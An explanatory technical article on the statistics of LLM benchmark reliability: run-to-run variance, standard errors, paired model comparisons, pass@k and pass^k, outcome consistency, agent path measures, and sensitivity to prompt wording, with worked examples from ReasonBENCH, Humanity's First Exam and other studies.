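*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured run-to-run variation on six tasks of 50 to 109 items each: arithmetic puzzles, college science, programming, questions that require several documents, Shakespearean sonnets and Humanity's Last Exam. The current version compares 10 strategies, such as step-by-step reasoning or searching a tree of partial solutions, all using the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. It separately compares 12 directly prompted models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek R1. The plan was 30 runs per configuration, though the appendix gives "up to 30" for the models and includes one case with 10.

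On the document questions, the best strategy was ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and looking things up, but it outscored the second-best strategy in only 77% of paired runs. A tester who ran each strategy once would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of failing to see that ReAct was better. If the scores vary roughly normally, averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the 77% to about 95%, though this estimate applies only to the same 100 questions. Among the models, o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs.

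To find the cause, the team then tested three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Two of the nine combinations scored a constant 0 or 1, so they had no variation to explain. In the others, scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Random token choice therefore isn't the whole explanation, but the result doesn't show that batching is the cause either. Some strategies make random choices of their own, and they call the model many times, so one changed reply can change everything after it.

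Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average score of all ten strategies without narrowing the spread. More reasoning effort increased the cost but did not reduce the variation. In the arithmetic puzzles, though, search strategies became more accurate and more stable when a perfect checker scored their partial solutions. Larger models also varied less than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps partly because a model that solves nearly every item has less room to vary.

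### The unexplained quarter

Potatmitis and colleagues also split the variance of all item scores into parts. "System" here means a strategy in one comparison and a model in the other.

| Source of variance | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Task, system, item and their combinations | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Whole-run effects | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Number of tokens used | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Unexplained | 24.8% | 26.7% |

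A whole-run effect raises or lowers a run's score across the items of a task taken together. Its share of about 1% does not support the team's conclusion that rerun noise is not what drives the variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that if items vary independently, the variance of a run's score is the average within-item variance divided by the number of items, so good and bad luck on single items mostly cancel out.

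Model B from the first section, for example, has the same chance of success on every item, so all of its variance comes from differences between runs of the same item. Even so, with 100 items, whole-run effects would account for only about 1% of that variance.

Most of the instability must therefore be in the residual, the part left unexplained after the analysis accounts for how well each system does on each item. The residual includes every case where a system got an item right on one run and wrong on another, so a residual of about 25% suggests that such cases are common.

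The residual cannot show what caused the differences between runs, because it would combine any effects of random tokens, rounding, changes by the provider and inconsistent grading. A language model graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The residual also pools all the models, so it does not measure the stability of any particular one. Its size depends on which systems are compared. Adding a very weak model would raise the share due to differences between systems and shrink the residual, even if every other model behaved exactly as before.

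### The standard error of a score

The standard error indicates how far a score is likely to be from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For scores that are roughly normal, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. With *N* items and *K* runs of each,

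variance of the score = *b*/*N* + *w*/(*NK*)

The between-item variance *b* measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item. The within-item variance *w* is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of success on one item. The standard error is the square root of the sum. Only the second term shrinks as *K* grows, so adding runs cannot make up for having few items.

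For a model with 80% accuracy, *b* and *w* add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under right-or-wrong grading. Suppose each is 0.08.

| Items | Runs of each | Answers to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.028 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 30 | 6,000 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 |

With 200 items, using five runs instead of one narrows the 95% interval from 5.5 points on each side to 4.3. However many runs are added, the standard error cannot fall below 0.020, the square root of 0.08/200. A single run on 400 items also gives a standard error of 0.020.

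The benefit of extra runs depends on the model. Model A always fails on the same items, so its *w* is 0 and its standard error stays at 0.040 with any number of runs. Model B's *b* is 0, so five runs reduce its standard error from 0.040 to 0.018.

To calculate the standard error, a tester averages the runs of each item, takes the standard deviation of the *N* item averages and divides it by √*N*. Treating 1,000 answers to 200 items as 1,000 independent items makes the standard error too small, 0.013 instead of 0.022 in the example.

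The other shortcut divides the standard deviation of the five whole-run scores by √5. This gives about 0.009, because it leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of items. Even for run-to-run variation alone, it is a poor measure. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items and five runs, an estimate based on whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the results for each item.

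ReasonBENCH's confidence intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of items, because they cover only repeats on the same items. The typical interval was 1.7 to 1.9 points wide after 30 runs. For a single task with 100 items and a *b* of 0.08, the choice of items alone would make the interval about 11 points wide. The narrow interval suits a developer who wants to know whether a rerun of the same test will give the same score, but it is too narrow for claims about a model's general ability.

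The standard error also needs correcting when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions about it. When Miller took this into account, the standard error tripled. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of treating paraphrases of one question as separate items. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

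### Why a lower temperature is no remedy

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeated runs, unless the model will be used at that temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items of a true-or-false test. Then the between-item variance *b* is 1/12 and the within-item variance *w* is 1/6. At temperature zero each chance becomes 0 or 1, so *w* disappears but *b* rises to 1/4. The total is the same as before, but more runs can no longer reduce any of it. Wang saw a similar shift on a test of code understanding, where between-item variance dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and within-item variance at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

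Lowering the temperature to zero can also change the score itself. If the chances of a right answer in Miller's example run from 1/3 to 1, expected accuracy is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at zero. If a test's answer is the first token, a better way to remove *w* is to score each item by the probability of the right token, which needs no repeats.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same items, a tester should subtract their scores item by item and compute the standard error of the differences. This is a paired comparison. Items that are easy or hard for both models then have little effect on the result. The variance of the difference between models F and G is

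(*b*_F + *b*_G − 2*c*)/*N* + (*w*_F + *w*_G)/(*NK*)

where *c* is the covariance between the two models' chances of success across the items. Suppose that each model has the variances from the earlier example and that their chances have a correlation of 0.75, so *c* is 0.06. With 200 items, the standard errors are:

| | One run each | Five runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
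| Paired | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

A 5-point lead is significant at the usual 5% level only if its standard error is below about 0.026. Here, only pairing and five runs together bring it that low.

Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that, with one run per model, only the items on which the models disagree contribute to the measured difference. If F alone solves 25 of the 200 items and G alone solves 15, F leads by 5 points. That lead comes from 40 items and has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be luck.

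Extra runs help more in paired comparisons because pairing removes much of the between-item variance but none of the within-item variance. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that within-item variance was usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 points with one run and no pairing, 8 points with either pairing or extra runs alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. The data came only from tests scored for correctness, and between-item variance can be larger at low temperatures.

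When many candidates are compared, the winner's score also tends to be too high, because it won partly by luck. Hu and Tang studied systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on fresh items when the test had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Anyone who picks the best of several prompts should measure the winner again on items not used to choose it.

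### More items or more runs

If unused items are available, adding them reduces the variance more than collecting the same number of repeat answers. For a fixed total number of answers, *NK*, the second term of the variance stays the same, and the first is smallest when every answer comes from a different item. A tester who has used 500 items of a 5,000-item benchmark should therefore add new items before repeating any.

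Extra runs make sense when new items are scarce or expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the paired example, a tester needs about 630 items with one run or about 230 with five. Using five runs requires nearly twice as many answers from each model, but about 400 fewer items to write and check. Miller calculates that for a benchmark fixed at 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, using ten runs instead of one would lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, under simple assumptions about difficulty.

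If the costs are known, the most economical number of runs is

*K* = √[(*w*/*b*) × (cost of a new item / cost of one run)]

For a paired comparison, *w* and *b* are the variances of the differences, which are 0.16 and 0.04 in the example. If a new item costs $20 and running both models on it once costs $0.20, it is best to run each model 20 times per item. For agents whose runs cost $5 a pair, four times is best. A pilot with a few runs of each item gives rough values for *w* and *b*.

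These calculations are for estimating accuracy. Measuring stability, for instance with pass^k, requires at least two runs of each item, because a single run gives no information about *w*.

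## How stability across runs is scored

After running every item several times, a tester can score stability by counting successes or by counting how often the runs match each other. A model that fails every item on every run scores 0 by the first method and 1 by the second.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures count successes over a chosen number of runs, *k*. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all of them do. If an item has a chance of success *q* on each run, and the runs are independent,

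pass@k = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

pass^k = *q*^*k*

A benchmark's score is the average over its items. With *k* = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal accuracy. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Rabanser and colleagues trace pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench.

To compute pass^k, the tester has to raise each item's success rate to the power *k* and then average the results across items. Raising the overall accuracy to the power *k* instead gives too low a figure unless every item has the same chance of success.

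In practice the tester doesn't know *q*, only that the model succeeded in *s* of *K* runs. Using *s*/*K* in place of *q* makes pass^k too high on average. The unbiased estimates use combinations, where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and is zero if *k* is larger than *n*:

pass^k estimate = *C*(*s*, *k*) / *C*(*K*, *k*)

pass@k estimate = 1 − *C*(*K* − *s*, *k*) / *C*(*K*, *k*)

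The first formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, only one of the five possible groups of four leaves out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.2.

The estimate only has to be right on average, so an item with four successes in five runs can score 0.2 even though 0.8 to the fourth power is 0.41. If every item has a true *q* of 0.8, about 33% of items will succeed in all five runs and score 1, another 41% will succeed in four and score 0.2, and the rest will score 0. The average is the correct 0.41. The shortcut with *s*/*K* would average 0.52.

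### Agreement and outcome consistency

The share of runs that give the most common answer, used earlier as a confidence figure, also measures stability and needs no answer key. An alternative is the share of pairs of runs that match. If ten runs give 42 seven times, 41 twice and 40 once, the most common answer has a share of 0.7, but only 22 of the 45 pairs match, or 0.49. The pair measure is safer with few runs, because the most common answer's share is 0.5 even when there are only two runs and they disagree.

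Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency, which compares passes and failures instead of answers:

outcome consistency = average over items of (2*q* − 1)²

(The success rate is *p* in the source paper, but *q* here to avoid confusion with confidence.) An item scores 1 if the model always solves it or never does, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score is a rescaled form of agreement between runs. At *q* = 0.8, two runs have the same outcome with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the score is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36. It also equals 1 − 4*w*, where *w* is the within-item variance used for standard errors.

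Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public results page, describes outcome consistency as returning the same final response every time. The formula doesn't require this, since an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question still scores 1.

An agent can also score well by failing the same tasks on every run. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker gets only 17% of tasks right but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. An agent with 95% accuracy is guaranteed an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, however its errors are distributed. The score therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy.

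### Two models with an accuracy of 0.8

Suppose models A and B from the first section attempt ten tasks. A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. B solves each task 80% of the time.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Chance that two runs agree on pass or fail | 1 | 0.68 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

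B is better for a programmer with a good set of automatic tests, who can rerun it until its code passes. This takes 1.25 attempts on average, and four are nearly always enough. Rerunning A doesn't help with the two tasks it can't solve.

B can be better even when the user can't check answers, if the answers are easy to compare. Running B five times and taking the majority answer will give the right answer at least 94% of the time, while doing the same with A leaves it at 80%.

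A is better for repeated work that nobody checks. Suppose the ten tasks are an office's monthly payroll jobs. A person can take over the two jobs that A always fails, but B fails about two jobs every month, usually different ones.

Each model has a 20% chance of failing a user who asks one random question once, so the gap in pass^4 (0.80 versus 0.41) does not matter to that user.

Pass^4 is also not the chance of completing a job with four different steps. If a job consists of four different tasks from the ten, A completes it only when it includes neither of the two tasks A fails, which is true of 70 of the 210 possible jobs, or 33%. B completes 41% of the possible jobs, even though its pass^4 is lower.

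Rabanser and colleagues mention an objection that separate reliability measures become redundant once a model is capable enough. This is true as accuracy approaches 100%, because pass^4 can't fall below accuracy to the fourth power. A model that is right 99% of the time has a pass^4 of at least 96%. At 80% accuracy, though, pass^4 can be anywhere from 41% to 80%.

### The correction to outcome consistency

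The formula (2*q* − 1)² replaced an earlier one that didn't work. In the preprint, the Princeton team divided the variance of an item's results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. For four successes in five runs, the calculation went like this:

1. The largest possible variance at a success rate of 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
2. The team used the sample variance, which divides the squared deviations by *K* − 1 instead of *K*. This gives 0.8/4 = 0.20.
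3. The ratio is 0.20/0.16 = 1.25, so the score is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25.
4. The software clipped negative scores to 0.

With five runs, the ratio is 1.25 for any mixture of successes and failures. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded twice. In effect, the measure was the share of items on which all the runs had the same outcome. Readers Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado independently reported the mistake to the team.

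The new version computes the variance by dividing by *K* and compares it with 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail item can have. An item that passes four of five runs now scores 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, which equals (2 × 0.8 − 1)².

The Princeton team attributes the error to the *K* − 1, but the denominator was the bigger problem. Changing only the *K* − 1 would have made the ratio 0.16/0.16, and every mixed item would still have scored exactly 0. Switching the denominator to 0.25 produced a smooth scale.

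The new formula is also biased upward when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds or fails at the flip of a coin has a true outcome consistency of 0. Five runs can't split evenly, however, so its score is always above 0:

| Successes in 5 runs | Probability | New formula | Unbiased form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 62.5% | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 1 or 4 | 31.25% | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 0 or 5 | 6.25% | 1 | 1 |
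| Average | | 0.2 | 0 |

Model B would score 0.49 on average with five runs, instead of its true 0.36. In general, the formula adds (1 − true score)/*K*. The unbiased form removes this:

unbiased outcome consistency = (*K*(2*s*/*K* − 1)² − 1) / (*K* − 1)

For four successes in five runs, the formula gives (5 × 0.36 − 1)/4 = 0.2. An easier way to get the same number is to count matching pairs. Six of the ten pairs of runs have matching outcomes, so the score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The team would also have got 0.2 by keeping the sample variance and changing only the denominator to 0.25, since 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.2.

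Individual items can have negative scores in the unbiased form. The tester should leave them negative, because clipping them to 0 would raise the coin-flipping agent's average to 0.125.

The Princeton team divides by *K* because it wants to describe the runs it observed, not estimate a hypothetical population. That is defensible when every agent has five runs, because the bias then doesn't change the expected order of the scores. The bias does matter when comparing a five-run study with a ten-run one, or when treating the scores as a property of the agent. Dividing by *K* − 1 instead would change the lowest and highest scores on the tracker from 0.55 and 0.87 to about 0.44 and 0.84.

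### An agent's steps and costs

An agent can reach the same result through different steps, and the cost can vary widely. Rabanser and colleagues score the similarity of the steps in two ways, both of which compare every pair of runs of a task and average the results.

The first compares how often each type of action occurs. It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are:

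JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

Here *P* and *Q* are the proportions of each type of action in the two runs, and *M* is their average. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the runs share no type of action.

The second measure takes order into account. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions into the other (the Levenshtein distance), divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1.

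Suppose an airline agent looks up the customer, looks up the booking, checks the policy and changes the flight. In a second run, it checks the policy before looking up the booking. Each action makes up the same proportion of both runs, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four actions, so the second score is 0.5. In a third run, the agent follows the original order but looks up the booking twice. When this run is compared with the first, the scores are 0.98 and 0.8.

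Rabanser and colleagues report that real agents show the same pattern, choosing similar actions from run to run but varying the order. Whether this matters depends on the task. Checking the policy before or after finding the booking is harmless, but changing the flight before checking the policy could be expensive. The formula gives both changes in order the same weight.

Path measures can still help a developer find faults. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested agents on slightly altered tasks from three benchmarks and found that comparing paths was far more sensitive than single-run accuracy. Small alterations could make an agent's whole strategy break down even though the agent had the knowledge the task required.

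For costs, the tester divides the standard deviation of the runs by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. Rabanser and colleagues average this over types of resource, such as money, time and calls to outside services, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

If five runs cost 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 cents, the coefficient of variation is 0.14 and the score is 0.87. If four runs cost 10 cents and the fifth costs 60, the mean is still 20 cents, but the coefficient is 1 and the score is 0.37. An agent that costs $5 on every run gets a perfect score, so the tester should report the average cost too.

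### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that applies pass^k to questions most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four, of which 79 families use images and 57 are text only. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

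Each family has a seed prompt and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout and keep the underlying logic, as Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for 16 right answers out of 16. If *q*₁ to *q*₄ are its chances of success on the four prompts, and the attempts are independent,

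family pass^4 = average over families of (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄)⁴

The corresponding ceiling, family pass@4, credits success in any of four attempts. DeepMind sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. Under the combinations formula, one wrong answer among a family's 24 would cut its stability score from 1 to *C*(5, 4)/*C*(6, 4), or one third.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and reached 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

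| Model | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Average of the top five | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 18.6% |

The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so even the weakest model could solve nearly every family within four attempts.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors had been spread evenly over all the prompts, it would have completed 70% of the families (0.978^16). It completed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families. This pattern is closer to model A's than to model B's, and it helps a user who can find out what those families have in common.

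Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the errors and miscounted objects 23%, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Extra reasoning helped much less with prompts with images than with text and symbols.

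Rojas also warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks because small errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail just over half of 23-step tasks. This warning follows from single-attempt accuracy alone. Family pass^4 adds no support because it measures repeated success on closely related questions rather than success on a chain of different ones.

The sample is 136 families, not 544 prompts or 3,264 answers, so DeepMind was right to resample whole families for its confidence intervals. For a score of 92.4%, the standard error could be as high as 2.3 points. Small differences between neighbouring models on the leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

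DeepMind used a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the screening took place in May and June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that the prompt was simple, that ordinary people could relate to it, and that a failure would look absurd.

DeepMind removed the easy questions that the panel got right 20 times out of 20. This filter makes sense, because questions that every model always answers correctly don't help compare models. But it means that 92.4% is not an estimate of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra handles easy questions in general, since the removed questions may well be the great majority of the easy questions people ask.

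Some seeds will also have qualified by chance. If each panel model has a 1% chance of getting a prompt wrong, there is an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts. The unchanged panel models would therefore probably do better on the same seeds a second time.

The panel's composition could also affect the ranking. Four of its five models came from Google and Anthropic, so the test probably exposes more of their weaknesses than of OpenAI's. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, this would favour OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had the two highest single-attempt scores. The size of this effect is unknown, but it wouldn't favour DeepMind's own models. Separate scores for seeds and variants would help, provided that DeepMind didn't screen the variants in the same way.

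People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed correctly and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models' figure is higher, though it also covers the variants. If human errors were spread evenly, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 in a row only 21% of the time. Human errors surely cluster too, so the real figure would be higher, but a person wouldn't necessarily score 100% on family pass^4 even though the questions are called "elementary".

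DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. It is also running a competition until 15 December for new everyday questions that current models get wrong. If DeepMind adds the winning questions to a later version, scores on that version won't be comparable with scores on this one, because the new questions will be ones that stronger models got wrong.

### Answer consistency and model size

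Humanity's First Exam requires an answer key, but *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured agreement whether the answers were right or wrong. The team, at IBM Research Brazil, asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times at three temperatures. A question counted as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same letter.

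These are some of the results on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question:

| Model | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | Consistent at temperature 1.0 | Accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 53% | 11% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 50% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 34% | 48.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 80.5% |
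| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 87% | 82.6% |

Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) typically answer 50% to 85% of questions consistently, while medium models (50 to 80 billion) exceed 95%. The figure for medium models holds only at low temperature and comes from three models on one benchmark.

The two groups also differ in more than size. Instruction tuning alone raised Llama 3 8B's consistency from 53% to 79%, which fits the earlier finding that tuning concentrates probability on a single answer letter. The team also tested small models on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. A Llama-based model with extra medical training answered 96% of them consistently at temperature 0.3, the same share as the medium models on general knowledge. Another medical model, BioMistral-7B, answered 75% of the questions consistently but got only 34% of those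 right.

Consistency can still be useful as a filter. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was 70% accurate at temperature 0.7, but 79% accurate on the 60% of questions it answered consistently.

The nine-in-ten rule is looser than its name, "0.99-consistency", suggests. A model that picks the same letter only 90% of the time would pass on 74% of questions. The rule can also miss a bad run. Mixtral's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 to 11 points between runs, compared with 0.1 for the other two medium models, even though nearly all of its answers counted as consistent. One failed run in ten would explain both the large deviation and the high consistency, since a question can pass with one different answer.

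The published MMLU-Redux figures also probably contain a copying error. Two of IBM's own Granite models, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 2 billion, have identical figures at all three temperatures.

Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The apparent conflict with this study may arise partly because they tested agents on long tasks, where a larger model may have more ways to reach a solution than on a multiple-choice question, and so vary more. Outcome consistency also gives a weak agent full credit for tasks it always fails. All the models in the IBM study are at least a generation old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

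### When variety is wanted

Someone who asks a model four times for a café name wants four different names. Pinhanez and colleagues therefore call consistency a requirement for most non-creative uses, and Rabanser and colleagues let testers leave path similarity out of the consistency score for open-ended creative work.

This is a strong objection to agreement and path similarity as general goals, but a weaker one to pass^k. If the grader accepts any short name that isn't taken, four different names can all pass. Most people who want variety still want every suggestion to be usable.

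On very hard problems, even variation between success and failure is welcome. Suppose one model proves a theorem in 1 run out of 50, another never does, and a computer can check the proofs. Outcome consistency is 0.92 for the first model and 1 for the second, so it ranks the model that never proves the theorem higher. A mathematician would care about their pass@50, which is 0.64 for the first model and 0 for the second.

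A customer service agent can vary the greeting in its replies, but it should give customers with the same claim the same refund. Pinhanez and colleagues say that in many countries, giving customers different answers to identical questions counts as deception or discrimination. A tester scoring such an agent's stability should compare the refunds and ignore differences in the greetings.

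## Changes of wording and format that should not matter

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the answer, for instance by rewording the question, whereas a stability test repeats the same input. People phrase the same question in many ways, so a model that fails an invariance test will give some of them worse answers than others. Its benchmark scores will also depend on the wording the tester chose.

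### Building the test

The tester takes an item with a known answer, writes changed versions, checks that the right answer is still the same, and runs every version with the same settings. Suppose the item is "Which planet has the shortest year? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Mars D. Earth". Common changes include:

- a paraphrase, such as "Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?"
- typos, such as "Whcih planet has the shortst year?"
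- different spacing or separators, such as "A)" instead of "A."
- a new order of options, which moves Mercury from B to D
- new names for things, such as calling a variable `x` instead of `total` in a programming problem

When the options move, the tester has to compare what the model chose, not the letter. A model that replies B to both versions has changed its answer from Mercury to something else. (The prompt families in Humanity's First Exam go further than these changes, since a variant there may involve different objects.)

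### Where the checking fails

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos to questions or deleted, merged or split words in them, then had a language model check 2,400 of the edited questions. It found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. The risky edits affected logical or mathematical terms, such as a split inside "greater than". Three experts who checked a smaller sample agreed with the model 94% of the time. Because the model approved almost everything, the experts probably rejected about 6% of the questions they checked, far more than the 0.2% the model rejected.

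*JudgeSense*, by Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), tests whether language models that grade other models' output give the same verdicts when the grading instructions are reworded. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one instruction asked the opposite question, which swapped the meanings of YES and NO and made every grading model look less consistent than it was. The team withdrew that version. A model-based check of the instruction pairs in the new version found no problems, but the team disregards this result because the checkers had consulted the program that generated the pairs.

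Some studies define equivalence too loosely. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes five kinds of rewriting as semantically equivalent. One of them adds unrelated history or fiction. Another adds hedges such as "roughly", but a request for roughly 500 words is less strict than a request for 500 words.

A change of prompt can also alter the task while leaving the right answer the same. The ten prompts in *SCORE*, a test by Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) of NVIDIA, include some that ask for step-by-step reasoning and one that demands a single letter. On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy with the single-letter prompt was so far below the rest that the team left it out of the main analysis. That prompt probably discouraged the models from reasoning before they answered. If so, the drop came more from reduced reasoning than from the change in wording.

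Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, and they note that a model may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language. A test built on such paraphrases could miss difficulties that real users' phrasing would cause.

### What each measure shows

Suppose a tester runs a benchmark in several wordings. These are the usual measures:

- **Spread** = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy, over the wordings
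- **Worst-case accuracy** = accuracy with the worst wording, or, in a stricter version, the share of items that are right in every wording
- **Accuracy ratio** = min(1, accuracy after the change / accuracy before it)
- **Flip rate** = share of items whose answer changes
- **Wording's share of variance** = [average of *s*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)] / [*a*(1 − *a*)]

In the last formula, *s*ᵢ is the share of wordings for which the model answers item *i* correctly, and *a* is the average accuracy. An item adds nothing to the numerator if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right for half the wordings.

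A model can get 80 of 100 items right before a rewording and 80 right after it, even though ten items went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. In that case, 70 items were right both times and 10 were wrong both times.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Spread | 0 points |
| Accuracy with the worst wording | 80% |
| Accuracy ratio | 1.0 |
| Right in both wordings | 70% |
| Items whose correctness changed | 20% |
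| Wording's share of variance | 31% |

The ratio is perfect even though correctness changed on a fifth of the items, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Real models show a similar pattern. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and found that a single wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability at the level of single examples came from the combination of wording and example, so a wording that leads to a wrong answer on one question may lead to a right answer on another.

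The cap on the ratio causes two more problems. It hides improvements, so a model that goes from 60% to 80% after a rewording scores 1 even though its accuracy has moved by 20 points. It also makes chance variation lower the average. If two harmless rewordings happen to give 76% and 84% against a baseline of 80%, their ratios are 0.95 and 1, which average 0.975.

Flip rates also need a careful definition, because a wrong answer that changes from A to C has flipped without changing correctness. With several paraphrases, some testers count an item as flipped if any of them changes the answer, as *PSF-Med* (2026) does for medical questions about images. That rate grows with the number of paraphrases: if each one independently flips 5% of answers, the rate is 5% with one paraphrase and 23% with five. Comparing every pair of versions avoids this growth. On a 500-question subset, *PSF-Med* found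 that the two methods ranked models in the same order, but their absolute values aren't comparable.

A flip rate also misses changes that don't alter the final choice, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. A tester with access to token probabilities can detect such changes by comparing the probabilities.

### Running the unchanged prompt again

In the 100-item example, correctness changed on 20% of items. If it also changes on 12% when the tester repeats the original prompt, only the remaining 8 percentage points can be attributed to the change in wording.

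The subtraction has an exact meaning. Let *q* be the chance of success on an item with the first wording and *q*′ the chance with the second. One run of each gives different outcomes with probability *q*(1 − *q*′) + *q*′(1 − *q*). Two runs of the same wording differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the first and 2*q*′(1 − *q*′) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two leaves

excess change = (*q* − *q*′)²

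With 100 items, an excess of 8 points could therefore mean that 8 items went from certain success to certain failure, or that the chance of success moved by 50 points on 32 items. The formula requires repeats of both wordings. If the two sets of changes were unrelated, the excess would have a standard error of about 5 points, so it might be due to chance.

Without this control, an unstable model can look sensitive to wording, as the comparison of models B and C showed. If a tester ran B, which has an 80% chance of success on every item, once on each of ten wordings of a 100-item test, the best and worst scores would typically be 12 points apart.

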